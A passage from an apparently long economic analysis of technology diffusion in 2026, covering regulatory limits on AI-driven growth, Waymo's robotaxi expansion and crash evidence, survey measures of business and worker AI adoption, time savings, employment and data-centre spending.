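Waiting also harms people. The state estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care, so a slow pilot for psychiatric renewals is not necessarily the safe choice. The case for slowing adoption as technology speeds up depends on damage growing with productivity. That seems unlikely for an app that can choose only among eight creams. It is more plausible for AI agents that gain access to more of a company's systems as they improve.

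### Whether rules can hold against large gains

When rules keep something valuable off the market, people can profit by getting round them. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, considered whether regulation could prevent AI from raising economic growth to about ten times its present rate in rich countries. They concluded that regulation could delay this growth but was unlikely to block it.

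Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI able to replace most human labour would be worth so much that governments would want to allow it, and that no government would want a rival's military to have better systems. Limits also become harder to enforce as training needs less computing power. They cite estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in computer vision halves every nine to 16 months. At those rates, a model that needs a huge and conspicuous data centre today would need between a thirteenth and a hundredth of the computing power in five years. A rule limiting training would have to cover ever smaller computers, and enforcing it would eventually require very intrusive surveillance.

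One historical example is Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home. The government prohibited skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but people smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers from the 1780s to the 1840s. By the 1840s the bans looked futile, and the government repealed them.

The British case is good evidence that one country can't easily keep a valuable technology from others that want it, but weaker evidence about rules on use at home. A foreign manufacturer who bought a smuggled machine could run it openly because his own government welcomed it. A hospital that used a forbidden AI doctor would have to hide it from patients, insurers and inspectors. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves mention a ban on unsupervised AI in hospitals or courtrooms as a way to slow AI's economic effect, and falling computing costs would not make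 such a ban much harder to enforce. The export bans eventually failed, but they may still have caused delay. They lasted about sixty years, and it is unclear how much sooner the machines would have spread without them.

Some restrictions have held for decades. Italy closed its last nuclear power stations in 1990 after a referendum, and thirty years later it had not opened another. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 and kept the ban for more than half a century. In both cases people had a tolerable substitute, such as gas-fired electricity or a slower plane. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble the control of nuclear weapons more than that of nuclear power. Countries have coordinated imperfectly to control nuclear weapons, and some have acquired them anyway because the incentive was so strong.

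Much depends on whether the people making each decision face that incentive. A president worried about a military rival might. A licensing board considering an acne app weighs shorter waits and cheaper visits against the risk of harm, and patients can already see a dermatologist instead. AI's total economic benefit would come partly from thousands of such permissions, each of which looks modest to the people who grant it. A government could be eager to have the best models and still leave most of these smaller rules in place.

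Competition between places puts pressure on some rules more than others. If one state makes it hard to build a data centre or a robot factory, the company can build elsewhere and sell to the same customers. The researcher Carl Shulman expects places that allow fast building to benefit. Medical care is harder to move, since Utah's permission doesn't help a patient in a state that forbids the service. The pressure on that state has to come from its own residents, who can see cheaper prescriptions across the border, or from companies that can show it a safety record from another state. Doctronic's founders were talking to officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri in January 2026, when their Utah pilot was only weeks old and had little safety record.

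## Driverless vehicles from first tests to city services

Driverless cars have met most of the obstacles described so far, including costly equipment, cautious regulators and workers who stand to lose from their adoption. For most of their history, they also weren't reliable enough to sell. This makes them a good case for working out how much each cause contributes to a long delay.

### From a research project to 15 cities

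Google began its self-driving car project in 2009. The project became Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet and is by far the largest American operator of driverless taxis, or robotaxis.

By 2016 much of the industry thought the technology was nearly ready. Reason's *Will Politicians Block Our Driverless Future?* reported that Ford, Toyota, Volvo, Tesla and Google expected self-steering cars to be widely available by 2020, and fully autonomous ones less than five years later. McKinsey projected that up to 15 per cent of new cars sold in 2030 would be fully autonomous. Economists were more doubtful. Only 14 per cent of a panel surveyed by Chicago Booth agreed that autonomous cars would improve American welfare over the next decade as much as smartphones had over the previous one.

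In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Carmakers had expected driverless cars to be widely available by 2020, but that year Waymo opened a driverless service to the public only in Phoenix. It added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. In October 2023 another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, and the Cruise car dragged her along the road. Cruise stopped its driverless service that month. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) write in *Rise of the machines* that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes.

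Waymo kept growing. The figures below all originate with Waymo or Alphabet, as reported in UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) and by the forecasting company FutureSearch.

| Date | Waymo's paid rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | about 400,000 |
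| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | "over half a million" |

The published count of Waymo's weekly rides grew tenfold in 22 months and then stayed flat, although the service spread to 15 metropolitan areas. Actual rides have probably risen more than the count suggests. FutureSearch reports that weekly driverless miles rose from about 3.9 million in the second quarter of 2026 to 6 million in late November, and estimates that Waymo now provides 550,000 to 700,000 rides a week. That is well short of the million a week that Waymo expected by the end of 2026 in its *2025 year in review* (2025).

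### Who gives permission

In the United States, the federal government regulates the vehicle itself. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards, investigates defects and collects crash reports. It wrote its standards for vehicles with human drivers. In February 2016 NHTSA told Google that software could count as the driver, but that the agency would still have to write rules on how such software should operate features like turn signals and headlight dimmers. A company can avoid much of this problem by adding its sensors and computers to a car with ordinary controls.

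States decide whether a car may drive itself and whether it may carry paying passengers. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) makes the first decision and the Public Utilities Commission makes the second. The state's position has changed a great deal since December 2015, when the DMV proposed requiring a specially trained driver in the front seat of every self-driving car. In August 2026 the commission let Waymo expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego. The approval covers 18 counties, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

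KPBS's *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (2026) reports that Waymo was ready to launch in San Diego despite local opposition. The city's transit board had voted to oppose any expansion without local regulation, and taxi drivers had complained of unfair competition. California cities can't approve, refuse or adjust robotaxi services, so the city council passed a resolution in September asking the state for more power (Trevellyan, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, 2026). Council members also asked the regional airport authority to keep robotaxis out, according to Mass Transit's *Should the San Diego airport ban robotaxis?*. The authority is one of the few local bodies that could do so, because it issues its own permits for ground transport.

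Waymo's access to Los Angeles International Airport depends on a construction project that better driving software would not speed up. The company has more than 1,000 cars in the city, but riders can't take one to or from the airport. An airport representative said in 2025 that Waymo could come in once the airport had finished its automated people mover, a train between the terminals and the roads outside. The project has been delayed for years and will open in February 2027 at the earliest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County*.

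Regulators can also withdraw permission. On 11 November 2026 the California DMV banned Waymo from every freeway in the state after three of its cars entered a closed construction zone and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that similar incidents in May had already led Waymo to suspend freeway rides and recall nearly 3,900 cars. This time Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide.

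Elsewhere it can be hard to tell whether the law is holding a service back or the company isn't ready. The clearest legal barrier was in New York, where state law required a person behind the wheel when Waymo applied to test there in 2025. In Philadelphia, Waymo was testing in July 2026 but had not offered driverless trips, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Britain passed a national law for automated vehicles in 2024 but left most of the detailed rules for later. Waymo's first two planned European cities are London and Munich. In China, city governments opened their streets to robotaxis earlier, and the technology company Baidu reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week there in October 2025. Waymo had reached the same number six months before, so the United States and China had services of similar size under very different permission systems.

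### The crash evidence

Most of the data come from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares the crashes it must report to NHTSA with police records of human crashes in the same areas. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the districts where it drives most. It also assumes that people fail to report 32 per cent of injury crashes, and raises the human figure to match. On this basis, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. Over the full distance, that is about 182 injury crashes, compared with an estimated 1,023 for human drivers.

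Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be 3.77 × 0.68, or about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower.

Teoh and his co-authors at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group, checked the claim in another way. They read the federal reports on 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and removed those that were not real crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a person was driving. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each of the remaining 736 to the police. Only 22 per cent met that standard, even with the doubtful cases included. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. This rate was 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, with a margin of error from 60 to 75 per cent.

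The two studies give very different injury crash rates for human drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's figure is 6.71 per million miles and IIHS's is 1.27, partly because IIHS uses the whole urban area while Waymo adjusts for the districts where it drives. Waymo's cars are 90 per cent safer than human drivers on Waymo's figures and 76 per cent safer on IIHS's. Estimates of how many injuries robotaxis prevent therefore depend heavily on which human drivers they are compared with.

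Insurance claims don't depend on what people tell the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Because three methods agree, Waymo's cars probably do crash less than human drivers on city streets.

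Critics mainly dispute how widely the results apply. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects to the small sample and the use of judgement in cleaning the data. Another problem is that a driverless car may be empty, which leaves fewer people to be injured in a crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared crashes of human-driven and driverless cars that involved an injury, an airbag deployment or a tow. Someone was injured in 66 per cent of the human crashes and 28 per cent of the driverless ones. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap in injury rates.

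Empty cars also add traffic. If half of Waymo's miles carried no passengers, counting all its injury crashes against the other half would double its rate to 1.34 per million passenger-carrying miles, still 64 per cent below the human rate. Neither study compares Waymo with sober, attentive drivers, which would be a harder test because the human average includes drunk and distracted ones.

The evidence is weakest on deaths. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have cited the rarity of catastrophic crashes as a limit of Waymo's data. The IIHS study found no fatal crashes in 50 million driverless miles, but human drivers would be expected to have only 1.1 over that distance, and a fleet with the same rate would have a one in three chance of having none. A fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below the human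 one. This evidence does not cover freeways, where Waymo has had its most recent trouble.

### Why it took so long

Most of the delay came from the difficulty of making the vehicles reliable. It took 11 of the 17 years since 2009 before the public could ride without a driver in any city, and neither regulation nor a lack of money explains that wait. Investors put about $80 billion into autonomous vehicles between August 2014 and June 2017. In March 2016 Chris Urmson, who ran Google's project, told senators that companies could already test the technology safely on the roads of many states.

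The cars also looked better in 2016 than they were. A study commissioned by Google estimated that self-driving cars crashed 3.2 times per million miles and human-driven cars 4.2 times. But those self-driving cars had test drivers who could take over. Without a driver, the software has to handle every rare situation, and it still fails in some. Since December 2025, Waymo has recalled cars for passing stopped school buses and for entering construction zones, and has paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars drove into flooded streets.

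The need to prove that the cars were safe delayed their expansion more than their launch. Waymo could collect driverless miles only after it had removed the drivers, and its total grew from about 50 million at the end of 2024 to 171 million a year later. It therefore reached the 136 million miles needed for even the simplest test on deaths only in 2025. Narayanan described this circular problem, in which safety and road experience depend on each other.

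Where rules already exist, permits seem to have delayed launches by months. Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026* reports that Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides within months, but that progress is much slower where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. In San Diego, Waymo began testing with drivers in 2025 and was ready to launch within weeks of the state's approval. An earlier permit might have brought the launch forward, but not by years. But a state law that requires a human driver rules out driverless service entirely.

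Vehicles, mapping and depots probably now limit expansion more than permits. Waymo planned to start in San Diego with a couple of dozen cars in an area of 40 square miles, and had to set up its own site to charge and clean them. In Houston and Dallas, it took riders from a waiting list for about six months before opening the service to everyone. Money is less of a constraint, since Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, but the company has to turn that money into cars and depots.

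The public's reluctance to ride has been a smaller obstacle than surveys suggested. In a 2016 poll by the American Automobile Association, three quarters of Americans weren't ready to trust a car to drive itself. Ten years later, nearly 150,000 people in Dallas had already ridden with Waymo when it opened to everyone there. A company with only a few thousand cars doesn't need most people to trust it. Public opinion has mattered more through its effect on politics, because one terrible accident can end a programme, as it did for Cruise.

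Driverless cars are therefore weaker evidence for slow diffusion than they first appear. For the first eleven of the 17 years since 2009, there was no finished product to adopt. Waymo's driverless miles in Phoenix then rose from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. The case is better evidence of how long it takes to get from an impressive demonstration to a system that can work without supervision. That delay is much more relevant to AI in jobs where mistakes are dangerous and nobody checks the work, such as prescribing drugs on its own, than to a chatbot whose user reads each answer before acting on it.

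### How long until robotaxis matter

Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Hubbard's figures from state data put the average Waymo ride in California at 4.25 miles. If rides elsewhere are about as long, then

share of US driving = 500,000 rides × 4.25 miles × 52 weeks / 3.2 trillion miles ≈ 0.0035 per cent

That is about one mile in 29,000. Counting all 6 million miles that Waymo's cars now drive each week, with or without passengers, raises the share to about one in 10,000. After 17 years, robotaxis are familiar in some cities but have almost no effect on national transport.

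Rapid growth could change this sooner than such a small share suggests. Starting from 0.0035 per cent in late 2026, passenger-carrying miles would reach 1 and 10 per cent of today's driving in these years:

| Growth in rides | 1 per cent | 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every two years | 2031 | 2033 |
| Doubling every year | 2035 | 2038 |
| 50 per cent a year | 2040 | 2046 |

The first row assumes that growth continues at its pace from May 2024 to March 2026. The last row is closer to the growth since then. Waymo's California rides in September 2026 were 50 per cent above those of September 2025. Its fleet grew at a similar rate, from just over 3,000 cars in December 2025, as reported by the journalist Claire Yubin Oh, to 4,488 in November 2026. Growth usually slows further as a technology moves up its S-curve, so it could be slower than even the last row assumes.

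Cars are the hardest part of a robotaxi service to scale up. Each Waymo car drives about 70,000 miles a year, but in California only 52 per cent of those miles carried a passenger in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a car carries passengers for about 36,000 miles a year. Carrying a tenth of American traffic, or 320 billion miles, would take nearly nine million robotaxis, about 2,000 times the present fleet. UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* reports that the company hopes to multiply its fleet about fivefold in 14 months. That would be faster than growing tenfold every two years, but 20,000 cars would still drive only about 0.04 per cent of the country's miles.

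On the fastest path, companies would add about four million robotaxis a year in the last two years before 10 per cent. Americans own roughly 260 million vehicles. If they replace a fifteenth of those each year, they buy about 17 million new ones, and robotaxis would make up almost a quarter of them. Hyundai has talked of building tens of thousands of cars for Waymo. Other companies could add to the total, but they have much smaller fleets and face the same regulators. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab a day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

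Remote staff are a smaller constraint. Waymo's cars in California stop for help from a remote worker 4.9 times per thousand miles. If each stop took one minute of the worker's time, a fleet that carried a tenth of American traffic would need about 25,000 full-time helpers, far fewer than the drivers it would replace.

Demand for robotaxis may slow before production does, because most American households already own a car. Under the replacement rule, a family with a working car compares the price of a robotaxi ride only with the cost of fuel, parking and wear. The price of a new car enters the comparison when the old one wears out, and if cars last 15 years, only about a third of them will wear out in any five-year period. Robotaxis can grow quickly for a while by taking passengers from taxis and serving people who don't drive. But for robotaxis to reach a tenth of all traffic, millions of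 households would probably also have to decide not to buy their next car.

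## How far AI has spread through businesses by late 2026

Published estimates of the share of businesses using AI range from under a fifth to nearly nine tenths. Researchers mostly have to ask people whether they use it, because nobody records every use of AI in offices, shops and factories. Waymo, by contrast, records every ride it sells, so its share of American driving is fairly easy to work out.

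*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys from the end of 2025. In the Census Bureau's survey of businesses, about 18 per cent of firms used AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions individuals, 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. In a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, firms that used AI employed 78 per cent of the workforce. The Atlanta survey is the American part of *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026), which covered nearly 6,000 firms in four countries.

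Companies have published some of the highest adoption rates. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives figures from the consultancy McKinsey and from Ramp, which handles corporate spending. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of people who had been through the bank's programme for small businesses.

| Survey or data | Period | Who is counted | What counts as use | Share |
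|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Early October 2026 | US businesses with employees | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | US businesses with employees | AI in a business function | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Second quarter of 2026 | US workers aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI for work in the past week | 39.2% |
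| Ramp | September 2026 | Businesses in Ramp's payment records | Paying for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | November 2025 to January 2026 | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Firm currently uses AI | 69% |
| Goldman Sachs | August 2026 | 2,473 past participants in its programme | Business uses AI | 86% |
| McKinsey | May to June 2026 | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | nearly 90% |

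### Why the estimates disagree

According to Allen, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 per cent of American firms but 56 per cent of employment, so it matters whether a survey counts firms or workers. A rate weighted by employment gives the share of people who work somewhere that uses AI. If one department of a company with 10,000 staff uses a chatbot, all 10,000 count. The economist John Haltiwanger told the Richmond Fed (2026) that the Atlanta figure of nearly 80 per cent had added to the impression that AI was spreading very rapidly, although it was weighted by employment.

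But weighting explains less of the gap than this suggests. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Kathryn Bonney and colleagues, reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32 per cent when weighted by employment. The Atlanta survey's figure of 78 per cent dates from about the same time. Weighting therefore accounts for about 14 of the 60 percentage points between the two surveys, and something else must explain the other 46.

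The differences between the surveys' results are probably due in part to who answers. The Atlanta survey goes to senior executives, who should know what their firm does but may also feel pressure to report that it uses AI. In the Census Bureau's survey, about a tenth of respondents say they don't know. The company surveys use samples that were never meant to represent all businesses. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Goldman Sachs surveyed owners who had chosen to join an entrepreneurship programme, and 86 per cent of them used AI, while the Census Bureau was finding rates of 21 to 24 per cent among firms with fewer than 50 staff.

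Measured adoption also depends on how the survey question is worded. The main European survey, described in the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), asks firms whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies for any purpose. Until November 2025 the US Census Bureau asked only about using AI "in producing goods or services". Among European firms that use AI, only about 21 per cent use it in production, while 35 per cent use it in marketing and sales. The paper calculates that if American firms followed the European pattern, the 7 per cent who reported using AI in production in early 2025 would correspond to 34 per cent using it for any purpose.

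When the Bureau broadened its question, the rate rose to 17 per cent, half of what was predicted. The list may explain the remaining gap, because an owner who sees "speech recognition" written down may remember the software that transcribes the firm's meetings, which a general question about AI might not bring to mind. Another possible reason is that American firms use AI less outside production than European firms do.

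### The Census Bureau's biweekly survey

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the best source for the share of American businesses that use AI, because its sample resembles the real population of firms. The Bureau selects 1.2 million businesses a year and contacts each one every 12 weeks, in two-week rounds of 200,000. At the end of 2025, about 20,000 businesses replied to each round, a tenth of those contacted. The Bureau has to assume that the businesses that didn't reply are similar to those that did.

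In autumn 2025 some readers of the survey concluded that AI adoption had stalled. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated that the employment-weighted rate had slipped to 11 per cent and noted a sharp fall among the largest firms. At the time, the survey asked only about using AI to produce goods or services. Since 17 November 2025 it has asked whether a business uses AI "in any of its business functions". Allen's figures imply that, between the old series and the new, reported use rose from about 5 to 12 per cent in manufacturing and from about 23 to 33 per cent in professional services. The proportionally larger rise in manufacturing makes sense if manufacturers were mostly using AI in the office and not on the production line.

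The two series can't be joined, because a government shutdown stopped the survey from 1 October to 13 November 2025 and the Bureau did not ask the same firms both questions in the same weeks. Comparing 10 per cent in September 2025 with nearly 25 per cent a year later would greatly exaggerate the growth in AI use.

Adoption has risen steadily within the new series. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts it between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026, ending at 19.8 per cent. By early October it had reached 24.6 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, a rise of almost one percentage point a month since May. The Bureau started using a new sample of businesses at the end of July, which may have slightly affected the comparison.

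Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculated rates by firm size from the Bureau's data file, averaged over the six surveys to early October. Among firms with 250 or more employees, 40.7 per cent used AI, up from about 30 per cent in February. The rate falls with firm size to 21.1 per cent for firms with five to nine employees, then rises slightly to 23.3 per cent for those with one to four. Many of the smallest firms are young, and Allen (as well as Yotzov and colleagues) points to higher use among younger firms. This fits the pattern in cotton and flour mills, where new businesses adopted the new source of power before established ones did.

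Among all but the biggest firms, AI use varies more by industry than by size. In May 2026 the Census Bureau found that 39.7 per cent of firms in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, used AI, compared with 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance and about 14 per cent in retail.

The Bureau changed its question again on 19 October because President Trump had ordered federal agencies on 29 September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their documents. It now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", and explains in brackets that this used to be called AI. IBTimes UK reports that in the next round of answers "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent, while "no" fell from 65.8 to 61.9 per cent and "yes" from 24.6 to 24.2 per cent.

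The small fall in "yes" answers is not evidence that firms were giving up AI. With about 20,000 replies, chance can easily move the figure by half a percentage point. Among firms that answered either yes or no, the share saying yes rose slightly, from 27 to 28 per cent. The increase in "do not know" is too large to be due to chance, and the new name is the most likely cause, although the Bureau has not explained the increase. For the next few months it will be hard to tell small changes in adoption from changes in how well people understand the question.

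Businesses have become fairly good at predicting their own adoption of AI. TechInformed describes a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis in which firms in 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 per cent. In late 2025, over 20 per cent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were.

### How deeply firms use it

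Most firms that have adopted AI use it for only a few things. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* covers 15 business functions, such as finance, customer service and research. Of the firms that used AI, 57 per cent had it in three functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds used it only to help people with tasks, not to do any task entirely.

Some workers use AI without going through management. Workers used AI for tasks in 23 per cent of firms, while 18 per cent of firms reported using it in a business function. Some firms also use AI that none of their staff operate, such as an automated customer service system.

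Goldman Sachs found a similar gap between use and reorganisation among small businesses. In its survey, 86 per cent used AI, but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations. Owners decided for themselves what "fully integrated" meant, so the true figure could be lower. But businesses are starting to use AI for more ambitious work. From 2024 to 2026, the share of AI users who applied it to financial analysis and planning rose from 18 to 42 per cent, while the share using it to write marketing material fell from 74 to 65 per cent.

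Payments data don't rely on businesses to report their own AI use. Ramp's index counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product that month. The index covers only the 85,000 or so businesses in Ramp's records, although the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the result as "more than half of all businesses". It also leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software, and it counts a company with one unused subscription the same as one whose staff use AI all day.

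More than two thirds of the executives in the study by Yotzov and colleagues used AI in a typical week, but the average use was only an hour and a half. The people deciding how to reorganise these firms therefore have rather little experience of what the newest models can do.

### Workers' uptake compared with the PC and the internet

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, began tracking individual use of generative AI in the Real-Time Population Survey, which now runs every quarter. By August 2025, 54.6 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used it, according to Quality Digest, far more than had used personal computers or the early commercial internet at the same point after launch. But at work, firms and workers are adopting generative AI only about as rapidly as they adopted PCs in the 1980s, according to the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on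 AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*.

In the year to August 2025, AI use outside work rose by 12.7 percentage points, while use at work rose by only 4.1. The software is the same in both places, which suggests that the gap comes from the circumstances in which people use it. People can try a free chatbot at home whenever they like, but at work they may need permission, access to confidential data and a job in which the output is useful.

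The comparison with PCs also favours AI in one respect, because employers had to buy a computer for each desk, whereas a worker can count as an AI user after asking a free chatbot one question. According to Allen, only 12 per cent of workers used generative AI every day in November 2025.

The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2 per cent of workers had used generative AI for their job in the past week in the second quarter of 2026, up from 28.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2024. In the logistic formula for adoption, these two points imply a k of about 0.28 if all workers eventually use it weekly, so going from 10 to 90 per cent would take about 16 years. Iowa's farmers took four and a half years to do the same with hybrid corn. If weekly use levels off at 60 per cent of workers instead, going from 10 to 90 per cent of that ceiling would take about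 ten years. Two observations can't show which curve is right, but adoption is gradual on both.

### Uneven use by task and place

People in the same job differ widely in how much they use AI, which averages don't show. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did, and which of those they used generative AI for. Two in five tasks had adoption rates above 20 per cent, but none exceeded 70 per cent. Use was highest in data analysis, interpretation and writing, and lowest in manual work and dealing directly with people.

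Researchers had tried to predict this pattern by scoring how well AI could do each task. Those scores explain between 7 and 44 per cent of the variation across tasks, depending on the score used. Clerical workers use AI less than the scores predict, perhaps because they handle private data or have to follow set procedures. People with more freedom over how they work use it more than predicted.

Bick and colleagues also found that workers who use AI for one task are more likely to use it for others. This may be because much of the effort of learning to use AI comes at the start. An accountant who spends a week learning to analyse spreadsheets with AI can then try it on letters and reports with little extra effort. If so, existing users will keep applying AI to more tasks for years, even without new users or better models. Or some people may simply like new tools, in which case the remaining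 workers may be harder to persuade.

AI companies can observe use directly in their own records. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, analysed a million conversations with Claude from August 2025 and compared countries using a simple ratio:

usage index = country's share of Claude use / country's share of working-age population

A score of 1 means a country uses Claude as much as its population would predict. Israel scored 7 and Singapore 4.57, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Within the United States, Washington, DC, and Utah both scored about 3.8, ahead of California. The report covers only Claude, so a country where people prefer a different chatbot would score low even if it used AI heavily. The report is also more than a year old. Even so, the link between Claude use and national income resembles the one for earlier technologies.

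Coding made up 36 per cent of conversations with Claude worldwide and over half in India. When businesses connected Claude to their own software, 77 per cent of the use involved delegating a task to the model, compared with about half on the ordinary chat service. Appel and colleagues found that these businesses weren't very sensitive to price. They were more often limited by a lack of context, because a model could not do a complex task well without information scattered around the company. Collecting that information may require expensive complementary investment in the firm's data and organisation.

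Chat records are a less reliable guide to which jobs use AI. In one dataset, more than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations are classified as editing written material, but only 2.4 per cent of workers are in occupations that officially include that task. Bick and colleagues explain that a lawyer's request for help with a contract and a scientist's request for help with a paper both look like an editor's work if the software classifying them has no data on the user's job.

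### Time saved, jobs and pay

The Real-Time Population Survey also asks people who used generative AI in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* reports that the time saved equalled 2.2 per cent of all working hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.4 per cent at the end of 2024. AI assisted 6.3 per cent of working hours, so it saved roughly a third of an hour per hour of use. The earlier calculation from Narayanan was based on a saving of a quarter of an hour per hour of use, with AI assisting at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

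These are people's own estimates, and they may well be too high, since people can easily remember the report that AI drafted in a minute and forget the time they spent correcting it. The estimates could also be too low for the heaviest users, because the top answer is "more than 4" hours. A manager who saves five hours a week and a programmer whose agents do 30 hours of work would both choose it.

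Only an increase in time saved adds to productivity growth. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, time saved rose by about 0.36 percentage points. If workers had turned all of that extra time into output, AI would have added nearly 0.4 points to growth in output per hour, but the firm gained less if they spent some of it on longer breaks.

Executives see less than that. In the study by Yotzov and colleagues, 89 per cent reported that AI had no effect on their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years. According to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), the average effect was a gain of 0.29 per cent. If that average came entirely from the other 11 per cent of firms, they gained about 2.6 per cent on average. The two sets of answers can be reconciled, because a firm's sales can rise or fall by several per cent in a year for other reasons, and few managers would notice a saving of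 1 or 2 per cent of staff time. The costs of reorganising may also be hiding some gains, as the J-curve predicts.

The executives expected larger productivity gains from AI over the next three years, averaging 1.4 per cent overall and 2.25 per cent in the United States. Even the American figure is only about 0.75 per cent a year, and 60 per cent of firms still expected no effect.

So far AI has eliminated few jobs in established firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that only 2 per cent of firms reported cutting jobs because of AI. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 6 per cent of the small businesses using AI had cut staff and 5 per cent had added some. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared industries in Europe and the United States and found no clear link between AI adoption and employment.

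These numbers are weaker evidence about the future. In the Census data, firms that used AI in more functions and spent more on changing their operations were more likely to report job losses. Workers' use of AI for individual tasks was not linked to job losses once those changes were taken into account. If job losses come with reorganisation, and most firms have not reorganised, losses would be rare now even if they become common later. The surveys may also miss firms that respond to AI by hiring fewer people, since nobody loses a job. The executives in the four-country study expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent over three years, while American employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 per cent.

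The effect of AI on pay is harder to establish. Higher-paying firms use more AI, but they also tend to be larger and more productive, and many paid well before chatbots existed. Comparing wages at firms with and without AI would therefore attribute differences to AI that it did not cause. A fair test would have to track similar workers from before they started using AI.

### Data centres and the growth figures for 2026

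The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate, which Axios reported in November. That rate shows how much the economy would grow in a year if it kept up one quarter's pace, so it is not directly comparable with the 2.1 per cent rise in output per hour, which covers a whole year. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter, after averaging only about 1.6 per cent over the previous three quarters. Quarterly productivity figures vary a lot, so one strong quarter is weak evidence about AI's effect.

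Part of the growth in GDP came from building data centres. TechInformed reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle invested $412 billion in 2025, equal to about 1.31 per cent of American GDP. To estimate how much such spending adds to growth, one has to take its increase, not its level, and leave out imports, which another country produced:

contribution to GDP growth ≈ spending as a share of GDP × growth of spending × share produced at home

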